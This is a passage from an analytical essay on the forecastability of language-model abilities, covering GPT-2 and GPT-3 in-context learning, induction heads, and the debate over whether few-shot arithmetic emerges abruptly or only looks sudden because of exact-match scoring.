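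In hindsight, these works are easy to pick out from the thousands of papers of their time. Together they contain most of the later recipe, but a reader would have had to combine them and drop what turned out to be wrong in each.

### What most language researchers believed

The best survey evidence dates from after the change. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 in which researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of language by computer) said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The survey covers 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those eligible.

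Only 17 percent of respondents agreed that, with the computation and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Respondents predicted on average that 47 percent would agree, which was the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 percent thought the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. 61 percent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on specific results from linguistics or cognitive science.

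The survey is weaker evidence about foresight than it looks. It took place two years after GPT-3, and its statement about scale covers *any* important problem for the rest of the century, so someone who had predicted BERT in 2015 could consistently disagree with it. The sample also leaned towards American academics and Twitter users. Still, the respondents had watched pretrained models take over their field, and most rejected the strong claim about scale. It would be odd if many more researchers had believed it in 2015.

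The clearest sign of what researchers expected is what they worked on. Bommasani and colleagues write that pretraining with language models was one subarea of NLP developing alongside others before 2019, and the base for the whole field afterwards.

### One shift or several?

The move to general pretrained models came through a series of small technical changes over about a decade, each of which enlarged the part of the system that tasks shared. Practice changed fairly sharply, however, as most of the field reorganised around BERT and its successors within a few years. No measurement from the period shows a network suddenly becoming general when it passed a certain size.

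Steinhardt infers that trends are breaking more and more often from four cases: storage in about 1995, computation in about 2015, few-shot learning in 2020 and grokking in 2021. His argument is affected by how one divides up this history. Counting word vectors, pretrained recurrent networks and fine-tuned transformers separately would add several more breaks in the 2010s, while treating the move from hand-written rules to shared models as one change would leave a single break lasting 30 years. He acknowledges that his list probably suffers from selection and recency effects.

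The grade depends on which part of the outcome we consider. Dai and Le, if not someone earlier, had *foreseen* that pretraining on unlabelled text would help with many language tasks. Weaver had also foreseen the use of statistics in translation, though most experts then dismissed it for decades.

It was probably *foreseeable with the means of the time* that a few pretrained models would replace most task-specific designs. By 2017, a careful reader had Dai and Le's results, the power laws of Hestness and colleagues, and a precedent in computer vision, where researchers had for years pretrained networks on a large labelled image collection and adapted them to other tasks. This judgement could be too generous, since the Decathlon's disappointing translation scores were also available in mid-2018.

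The date of the move gets the lowest grade, *not foreseeable without running the system*, because no known method would have predicted the year. It depended on the invention of the transformer and on how quickly thousands of researchers changed their habits.

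## Was GPT-3's in-context learning a surprise?

Prompting depends on in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from instructions or examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given the prompt "France: Paris. Spain: Madrid. Lithuania: Vilnius. Brazil:", a capable language model will continue with "Brasília". Given "France: euro. Japan: yen. Brazil:", the same model will continue with "real". Both prompts end with "Brazil:", so only the earlier examples can account for the difference.

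The year before GPT-3, OpenAI published results showing a weaker form of in-context learning and a trend in how it grew. Yet Steinhardt describes the ability as unexpected and as appearing only at large scales, and Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody anticipated it.

### GPT-2's weaker version

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues trained four models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the largest of which was GPT-2. They used 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Such text contains accidental demonstrations of many tasks. On one page, for example, someone complains about the word "perfume" and adds that it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model that can translate will predict the last word better than one that can't. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large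 enough model would begin to learn such tasks simply because learning them helps it predict text.

They then ran the models on standard tests without training them on any of the tasks. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on questions about a passage, where people score about 89. It matched or beat three of four older systems trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers. When the researchers typed "TL;DR:" after news articles, GPT-2's summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random (21.4 against 21.0 on a measure of word overlap). Without that hint, the score fell to 15.0. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest model answered no more than 1 percent.

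GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU when translating French to English, far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired sentences. Radford and colleagues still called the result "surprising to us", because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" labelled all of these results zero-shot, meaning that the models had no training on the tasks. Some would now be called few-shot, because the translation prompt included pairs of English and French sentences and the prompt for factual questions included answered ones. So few-shot prompting of a language model had already been published in 2019.

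The abstract of the GPT-2 paper also contains something close to a forecast. It states that raising a model's capacity improves zero-shot performance "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of parameters $N$ adds about the same number of points:

$$\text{score} = a + b \log_{10} N$$

One of the tests, LAMBADA, gives an idea of how useful this was. It consists of passages whose last word people can guess only from the wider context. The four models got 46, 55, 60 and 63 percent of these words right. A straight line fitted to those scores rises by about 15 points per tenfold increase in model size and reaches 96 percent at GPT-3's size. A line through only the two largest models reaches 84 percent. GPT-3 scored 76 percent with no examples in the prompt and 86 percent with 15. The comparison is rough, because the training text and the prompts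 changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But anyone who extrapolated the 2019 trend would have expected a large improvement, possibly larger than GPT-3's.

### Earlier networks that learned from their input

The idea that a network could learn with its weights frozen was almost twenty years old when GPT-3 appeared. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a recurrent network on many different mathematical functions. At each step the network received a new input and the correct output for the previous one. After training, they froze the weights, and the network could still learn an unfamiliar function of the same type from a series of examples, storing what it learned in its running summary of the input. In 2016, Vinyals and colleagues trained networks to sort images into categories absent from the training data, given one or a few labelled pictures of each. Researchers call this approach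 meta-learning, or learning to learn.

The GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues cites both works as related to few-shot prompting. In each case, a network trains on a wide range of tasks and then adapts quickly to a new one. The meta-learning researchers designed the range of tasks themselves, whereas GPT-3's tasks occurred naturally in ordinary text.

Radford and colleagues explained why designing the tasks was impractical for language. For a system meant to generalise across tasks, each labelled dataset counts as a single training example, and machine learning systems of the time needed hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well. The two most ambitious projects had trained on 10 tasks (the Decathlon of McCann and colleagues) and 17 tasks. Web text was a way to get far more tasks without building labelled datasets.

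A reader in 2018 who knew the meta-learning work had reason to think that a language model would learn from its prompt if its training data contained enough tasks. The reader would still have had to notice that ordinary web text might already contain enough. If anyone said so publicly before GPT-2, it did not become well known.

### The hypothesis behind GPT-3

Brown and colleagues described GPT-2's approach as far inferior to fine-tuning, noting that it scored 4 percent on factual questions and trailed the best system by more than 35 points on questions about a passage. They argued that the gap might close with scale. Loss was falling smoothly as models grew, and in-context learning requires a model to store many skills in its parameters, so they thought it "plausible" that this ability would improve strongly too. They presented GPT-3 as a test of this hypothesis.

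OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and tested them with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contained as many examples as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100.

Averaged over 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, zero-shot performance rose steadily with model size, and few-shot performance rose faster. Brown and colleagues found "relatively smooth scaling" for most tasks in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. Given a few examples, the largest model scored 85 on the passage questions, compared with 55 for GPT-2, and answered 29.9 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 4.1 percent for GPT-2.

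They wrote up this hypothesis after seeing the results, so on its own it is weak evidence of foresight. But it fits the log-linear claim of 2019 and OpenAI's heavy spending on scale. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type, and when Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, they could not afford to train the model again. OpenAI must have expected something from such an expensive run, but it may have been counting mainly on lower loss and better fine-tuning. Public documents don't establish how confident its researchers were about few-shot prompting.

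### The jump in translation

Steinhardt's evidence for an abrupt change is a jump in translation scores from about 5 to about 25 BLEU, and the full results in the GPT-3 paper confirm this jump. With 64 examples in the prompt, the French-to-English score rose from 5.0 BLEU at 125 million parameters to 25.5 at 350 million. Scores for translating German and Romanian into English show similar jumps, and scores in the other direction show smaller ones.

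| Parameters | French to English, instruction only (BLEU) | French to English, 64 examples (BLEU) | LAMBADA, no examples (%) | LAMBADA, 15 examples (%) | SuperGLUE average, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.8 | 5.0 | 42.7 | 22.0 | 50.2 |
| 350 million | 2.5 | 25.5 | 54.3 | 40.4 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.1 | 31.1 | 63.6 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
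| 2.7 billion | 20.6 | 33.7 | 67.1 | 78.1 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 15.1 | 34.9 | 70.3 | 79.1 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 21.8 | 36.6 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 21.2 | 39.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 73.2 |

(SuperGLUE is a collection of eight tests of language understanding.)

The jump is real, but it happens between the two smallest models, both of which are smaller than GPT-2. The second has 350 million parameters, about as many as the largest BERT model from 2018. Above that size, the few-shot curve climbs by one to three points at each step. OpenAI could have found the jump by training a model with one five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so this curve is poor evidence for an ability that appears only at large scale.

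The change in training data probably explains much of the difference from GPT-2. The 350-million-parameter model scored more than twice as high as GPT-2 with less than a quarter of the parameters. GPT-2's training data included about 10 megabytes of French, or under two million words. GPT-3's training text was 93 percent English, but *MT Weekly GPT 3* (2020), a post on a machine translation blog, points out that the rest came to 21 billion words. Steinhardt acknowledges that the model size at which an ability appears can depend on the training data.

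How sudden the improvement looks also depends on the prompt. With only an instruction, French translation stays below 4 BLEU up to 1.3 billion parameters, rises to 20.6 at 2.7 billion, and falls to 15.1 at 6.7 billion. Brown and colleagues describe translation as improving smoothly with size in all three settings, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The 350-million-parameter model scored 2.5 with only the instruction but 25.5 with examples to follow, so it evidently could translate. Anyone who tested it with only the instruction would have concluded that translation requires a model about eight times larger.

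On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt went from mostly hurting performance to helping it as models grew. The prompt presents each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. This format lowered the smallest model's score by 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10. It lowered the scores of three of the four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and raised the score of every larger one. A researcher who had tried it in 2019 on models no bigger than GPT-2 could reasonably have concluded that examples do more harm than good on this task. The reversal isn't visible in the average over 42 benchmarks, because averaging changes that happen at different model sizes produces a smooth line.

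### Reactions in 2020

People who wrote about GPT-3 in 2020 disagreed about whether it was surprising. nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who worked in language processing and had used GPT-2 heavily, called it "just a bigger GPT-2" within days of the paper's release. The blogger considered the paper about the least interesting one on transformers imaginable in 2020, and thought GPT-2 was the real advance because it had demonstrated the power of much larger models before people knew about it.

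In the most upvoted reply, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed about the facts but drew a different lesson. He thought the GPT-2 paper had predicted that scaling up the same design would lead to more general capabilities, and that GPT-3 had confirmed the prediction. nostalgebraist accepted this description and called the prediction familiar but previously untested.

Another commenter asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters, and suspected hindsight bias. nostalgebraist answered that the scaling reported for GPT-2 would have implied better few-shot scores, with fine-tuned models still well ahead. That answer is reasonable, but it isn't a forecast because it came after the results. In the same exchange, nostalgebraist did forecast that people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompting as a practical tool. That was mostly wrong. Developers still fine-tune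 their models, but most users now give a model its task by writing a prompt.

Translation researchers had more reason to be surprised. *MT Weekly GPT 3* called GPT-3's translations surprisingly good, given how little of its training text was in languages other than English. GPT-2's translations had surprised Radford and colleagues for the same reason a year earlier.

Earlier in 2020, Bisk and colleagues pointed out that doubling the size of the largest language models had recently improved LAMBADA accuracy by only 1.5 points. Brown and colleagues quote their conclusion that adding orders of magnitude more hardware and data "is not the path forward". At 1.5 points per doubling, going from the previous record holder's 17 billion parameters to 175 billion would have raised accuracy from 68 to about 73 percent. GPT-3 reached 76 percent with no examples, slightly above this trend, and 86 percent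 with examples. Most of the gain beyond the trend therefore came from in-context learning.

Bommasani and colleagues claim that nobody anticipated in-context learning. This is too strong, at least for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but it is more plausible for the step to GPT-2. Steinhardt's remark covers both models, and he knew the GPT-2 results well, since Radford and colleagues thank him for comments on a draft. If he meant that in-context learning was unexpected before 2019, there is little evidence that he was wrong.

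### Learning a task or recognising it

Examples in a prompt might teach a model something new, or they might only show it which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues were unsure which was happening and suspected that it varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, because 64 sentence pairs contain far too little French to teach the language. Using an invented word is a better candidate for learning from the prompt. When GPT-3 was told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote a sentence about a little sister who got excited and started doing "crazy farduddles". nostalgebraist thought this experiment more remarkable than most of the others in the paper and was puzzled that the researchers had tried it only six times.

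Bayes' theorem describes how recognition could work. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, model a network as an ideal reasoner that is unsure which task it faces. In a simplified version of their formula with two candidate tasks, the probability that the reasoner gives to the correct next answer after $n$ examples is

$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,n+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,n+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,n} + \rho_- P_-^{\,n}}$$

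Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the right task, and $P_+$ is the probability of each correct answer if that is the task. $\rho_-$ and $P_-$ are the same quantities for the wrong task.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 1 percent probability to the task being translation. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 if it is translating and 0.05 otherwise, so $p_0$, the probability of a correct answer with no examples, is about 0.05. Each example makes translation ten times more likely relative to the alternative, so the probability that the task is translation rises from 1 percent to 9, 50 and 91 percent over the first three examples. The probability of a correct answer rises to 0.09, 0.28 and 0.46. The model's skill at translation stays at 0.5, and the examples only raise the probability it assigns to translation being the task. Something similar may explain why the 350-million-parameter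 model translated so badly from an instruction and so much better from examples.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small GPT-2-style networks trained on symbols from five artificial random processes. They fitted it to the first 5 percent of the points on each curve and predicted the rest. The average error was about 5 percent of the mean value, compared with 6 percent for a power law and 8 to 11 percent for two other formulas. When they fitted the formulas to all the points, all four did about equally well, so the fit alone is weak evidence that the networks reason this way. But the predictions do show that performance with a few examples can be enough to forecast performance with many, at least in small networks.

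### Induction heads

Researchers have traced the simplest kind of in-context learning to a specific circuit. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and collects the values in proportion to how well they match:

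$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}$$

(The formula leaves out a constant that scales the dot products.) One can think of the query as describing the information that would be useful at a position, and the key as describing the information available from a position.

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Most readers of the passage "Professor Quill arrived late. Everyone stared at Professor" would expect "Quill" next, even if they had never seen the name before. A transformer can make the same prediction with two heads in successive layers.

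1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Quill" attends to the word before it. It adds to the vector at "Quill" the information that the preceding word was "Professor".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Professor" has a query that matches any position whose preceding word was "Professor". The best match is "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" from that position, which makes it the likeliest next word.

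The circuit needs two layers. In a single layer, the key at "Quill" depends only on that word and its position, so it contains no information about the words before it for the head to match.

Olsson and colleagues described this circuit and its formation in 2022. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. Early in training this measure improved abruptly, and induction heads formed at the same time. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models showed the improvement too. In small models, disabling the heads removed most of the in-context learning. In large models, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time.

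Copying "Quill" is much simpler than translating a sentence. The prompt about capital cities contains no earlier "Brazil" to match, so a model has to match on a looser similarity, such as both words being names of countries. Olsson and colleagues found heads in larger models that match this way, including some that match words across languages. This makes it plausible that few-shot learning builds on induction heads, but it does not explain how GPT-3 does any particular task.

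Induction heads also appear in very small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examined saved copies of five published training runs from the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters. After about 1.1 billion tokens of training, the models were hardly better at predicting a repeated random sequence than a new one. By the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they were better by 9.7 nats, an enormous difference. The smallest model in the GPT-3 study trained on 300 billion tokens, so all eight models in that study almost certainly had induction heads. These heads form abruptly during training, and their formation can't explain why few-shot performance kept rising with model size.

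### Which data produce the ability, and how it can fade

Induction heads form only if they help predict the training text. Howe trained 10 two-layer networks on an artificial language in which passages never repeated, and none developed previous-token heads or induction. All 30 networks trained on the same language with repetitions learned induction.

Chan and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, and varied the statistics of the data. In-context learning appeared when the data contained many rare characters and were bursty, meaning that a character which occurred once in a sequence was likely to occur again soon. The networks memorised the labels in their weights instead when there were few characters, spread evenly. Ordinary language is full of rare words and is also bursty. For example, a person's name may be absent from thousands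 of pages and then appear twenty times on one.

Models can lose the ability with more training. Singh and colleagues (2023) kept training transformers on data of this kind and found that in-context learning could emerge and then fade as the networks came to rely on memorised labels, even though the loss continued to fall. Howe found that the ability also partly faded in a real language model, the smallest Pythia, where the score for induction heads dropped from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an ability that appears during training will still be there at the end.

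A researcher with the right question could have done the experiments of Chan and colleagues in 2019, before GPT-3. Nobody had described induction heads yet, but the relevant statistics of ordinary text were easy to measure, and small transformers were cheap to train.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama and Wilcox have shown that training settings largely determine when induction heads form. They predict the timing from the batch size, the length of the text passages and statistics on how often pairs of words repeat, all of which a developer knows before training begins. Howe's results on Pythia are consistent with this. All five runs used the same batch size and passage length, and all five acquired induction after about the same number of tokens, even though the largest model was nearly six times the size of the smallest.

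A formula based on settings gives the same prediction for every run with those settings. To find out how much such runs differ, Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, so even a prediction at the midpoint of that range would have missed some runs by almost 900 steps.

Howe got closer by tracking previous-token heads, the first half of the circuit. Induction appeared a median of 975 steps after the score for these heads passed a fixed threshold, a warning of about 15 percent of the total time induction took to appear. Runs that crossed the threshold early also acquired induction early, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (where 1 would mean exactly the same order). The training loss predicted the order equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the change was practically under way. The score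 for previous-token heads is thus a progress measure, a quantity that shows an ability forming before ordinary test scores do.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and used it to predict a 300-step interval in which induction would appear in each new run. With a wider network and fewer repetitions in the data, induction appeared within the interval in 10 of 10 runs, and with a different artificial language it did so in 9 of 10. But changing the learning rate or batch size could more than double the gap between the warning and the appearance of induction, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion. Across 80 runs, the warning came at a median of 84 percent of the time induction took to appear.

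The rule can also give false alarms. Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous word is useful in itself, then used it to train 10 networks that were unable to learn induction. The rule gave a warning for all 10. These false alarms disappeared when the rule required an early change in the network's behaviour as well as the previous-token signal.

Both approaches depend on knowing which circuit to look for. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads by studying networks that already had them, but researchers don't know which circuits will underlie abilities that no model has yet. Howe's method also works only after most of the training that precedes induction is done. Developers can use it to predict that induction is about to appear in a run, but not to decide whether to start the run.

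### Existence, timing and breadth

It was *foreseen* that a larger model would be better at picking up tasks from its prompt. The GPT-2 paper reported in 2019 that the ability existed and improved with model size, and OpenAI acted on that trend. The ability's first appearance, in GPT-2, was probably *foreseeable with the means of the time*. Meta-learning research had shown that networks can learn from their input, and researchers had language models to try it on. This second grade is less certain because the reasoning behind it looks much more obvious now than it did in 2018.

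The moment in training when induction heads form was *foreseeable only with later means*, because Olsson and colleagues first had to identify the circuit. But OpenAI could have used 2019 methods to find the model size at which few-shot translation starts to improve sharply, by training two small models on the new data.

The range of tasks GPT-3 could do gets the lowest grade, *not foreseeable without running the system*, at least with any method known in 2020. On a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, all seven smaller models scored close to 33 percent, the score expected from guessing, and the largest scored 40 percent. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the smaller models were also close to chance, and the largest scored at chance. Nobody could have told from the smaller models' scores which test the largest would do better on. GPT-3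 also scored very differently on tasks that people would consider similar. When given examples to follow, it could remove stray symbols from a word ("r e!c.i p r o.c a/l") 67 percent of the time, but with the same number of examples it could restore a reversed word less than 1 percent of the time.

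## Did few-shot arithmetic appear suddenly, or did the scoring make it look sudden?

In 2020, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model could add most pairs of three-digit numbers, while the next largest got more than nine in ten wrong. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically to do arithmetic. The result became a standard example of an ability that appears suddenly once a model is large enough. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had hidden a steady improvement as model size increased.

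### OpenAI's test

OpenAI wrote ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each, with questions such as "What is 98 plus 45?". It scored the answers by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model solved 100 percent of the two-digit additions and 80.2 percent of the three-digit ones. It solved 25 to 26 percent of four-digit addition and subtraction problems and 9 to 10 percent of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit problems and less than 10 percent of everything else.

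Examples raised the largest model's score on four-digit addition from 4.0 percent with none to 14.0 percent with one and 25.5 percent with several. But even without examples, the model did significantly better than the smaller models did with them, so prompting doesn't explain the gap between the models.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic. OpenAI searched the training data for its three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would have missed sums set out in columns, for example. But the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

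### Smooth loss, abrupt ability

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* gives three-digit addition as its first example of an ability that appears abruptly. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of problems right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. The paper compares overall loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall loss barely changes.

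A large improvement in arithmetic can barely change a model's average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 while a larger one gives it 0.8. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 nats to 0.2, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00004 nats, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. So a smooth loss curve is compatible with an abrupt gain in ability, but this doesn't explain why arithmetic in particular should improve abruptly, and the paper says the reason is unclear.

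Wei and colleagues list arithmetic first among their emergent abilities (those that only larger models have). They report that three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. But the size required depends on more than the task. On a mixed arithmetic test, GPT-3 began to improve at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. Their list also puts eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters, for models fine-tuned to write out the intermediate steps.

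Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that exact-match scoring can make many small improvements look like one sudden one. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six other tasks and found that it was already falling with model size among small models whose ordinary scores were flat. They did not think this settled the matter, because it did not let them predict the model size at which ordinary scores would start rising sharply.

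### Cubing a smooth curve

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the objection into a formula. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$. The probability $p$ of getting one token right is the exponential of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right independently, then

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p(N)^{L}$$

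where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Raising $p$ to a power keeps the score near zero until $p$ is fairly high, after which the score climbs steeply. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, is about $L(1-p)$, which falls in step with the error rate.

If each digit of a three-digit answer counts as one token, the cube root of the exact-match score gives the accuracy per digit.

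| Parameters | Three-digit additions right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | under 1% | under 0.22 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.93 |

Between the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, the largest under 6 billion, and the 175-billion-parameter one, the exact-match score rises at least eightyfold and the accuracy per digit roughly fourfold. Exact match gains about 3 points per doubling of model size up to 13 billion parameters, and about 19 points per doubling from 13 to 175 billion. Accuracy per digit gains at least 9 points per doubling in the first interval and about 13 in the second, which is much closer to a straight line.

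The gap in size between the two largest models also makes the change look more sudden. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold difference, and nearly all of the improvement in three-digit addition occurs between those two sizes. Exact-match accuracy might have risen steadily across that range or jumped at some point within it, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

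### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on OpenAI's public GPT-3 models. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump at larger model sizes. Token edit distance, the number of tokens added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, improved smoothly with model size. Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test problems, because a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will often score zero on a small test. On the larger test, every model did better than chance even on exact match.

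This is good evidence that the small models could do some arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly with size, because there were only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so the curve has no points between them, which is the region that matters most.

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had marked by hand appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade (1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability, otherwise 0). That figure is weaker evidence if most of the tasks used one of those scores anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues got stronger evidence by rescoring tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump in multiple-choice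 grade. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One family of small transformers got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters as the networks grew. When the researchers gave credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly, the same family seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. This proves that a scoring method can make steady improvement look sudden, but not that it did so in any particular language model. The researchers write that language models may still have emergent abilities and that they are disputing the earlier claims about them.

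### Where the simple formula fails

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, and OpenAI's results show how much this matters. If GPT-3 got each digit right 93 percent of the time, it should solve about 75 percent of four-digit additions and 69 percent of five-digit ones. It solved about 25 percent and 10 percent. GPT-3's scores imply that its accuracy per digit was 100 percent on two-digit problems, 93 percent on three-digit, 71 percent on four-digit and about 62 percent on five-digit. The formula doesn't account for this drop in per-digit accuracy on longer sums.

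The sharpness of the rise also depends on whether accuracy is calculated per digit or per token. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a single token for every number up to 520 but splits most larger numbers, so most answers to the three-digit problems were probably two tokens long. Taking square roots instead of cube roots gives accuracies of 0.10, 0.28 and 0.90, a noticeably sharper rise than in the table. In addition, about half of the three-digit problems have four-digit answers. Since OpenAI drew the numbers from 0 to 999, about one problem in 100 involved two numbers below 100, which could account for all of the smallest models' correct answers.

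More recent evidence suggests that the formula works better with the number of carries than the number of digits. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model without a calculator or code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Many of the errors occurred at "close carries", columns that add up to 9 or 10, where the model carried on a 9 or failed to carry on a 10. If a model fails at each close carry with probability $q$, its chance of getting a sum with $n$ close carries right is $(1-q)^n$. On problems with 15 close carries, assuming a constant $q$ often matched where the first carrying error occurred, though not perfectly.

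But another common error, misaligning the two numbers, makes nearly every digit wrong at once. GPT-5 made most of its mistakes this way. It was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which no formula based on independent digits would predict. This is apparently because its tokens hold three digits each, and other lengths leave a shorter token at the end.

### Could anyone have used a smooth score in 2020?

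Schaeffer and colleagues published their smooth curves three years after GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper gave only exact-match scores for arithmetic, so its readers had no smooth curve to extend. But OpenAI could have made one, because it had the smaller models and counting correct digits requires no new theory.

A rough reconstruction suggests how useful such a curve would have been. With model size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the exact-match scores at 2.7 and 13 billion parameters gives about 20 percent at 175 billion. A line through the per-digit accuracies, with the result cubed to cover all three digits, gives between 49 and 94 percent, depending on whether the 2.7-billion model scored just under 1 percent or only the 0.1 percent expected from random digits. The true figure was 80 percent. The second forecast is imprecise, but it correctly pointed to a large improvement, and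 the 13-billion model it relies on needed only about a thirteenth as much computation as the 175-billion model.

This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in 2020 would have had no particular reason to choose a straight line or to cube the result. The same method would also have greatly overestimated GPT-3's scores on longer sums if applied to its three-digit accuracy.

### Does partial credit matter?

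People who use a model for arithmetic usually need the whole answer to be right. If the sum of 347 and 286 is given as 623 or 133 instead of 633, two of the three digits are correct, but the first answer is off by 10 and the second by 500, and an accountant couldn't use either. A model that gets 99.9 percent of digits right is useful as a calculator, while one that gets 43 percent right is useless. Exact match measures this difference, and in that sense the jump it shows is real.

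Gradual improvement in a harmful skill can also cause a sudden change for victims. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete 12 percent of its attacks, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time will complete 82 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore does little to reduce the worry about what larger models will be able to do, but it does affect how much warning we get. A developer can see the change coming by measuring success at each step of an attack, and would probably miss it by counting only completed attacks. But the developer has to know which steps to measure, which is much easier for addition than for an ability nobody has thought of yet.

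### Thresholds that survive a smooth score

Some jumps remain even when the scoring changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. On eight sets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two versions of a set of mathematical word problems), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed.

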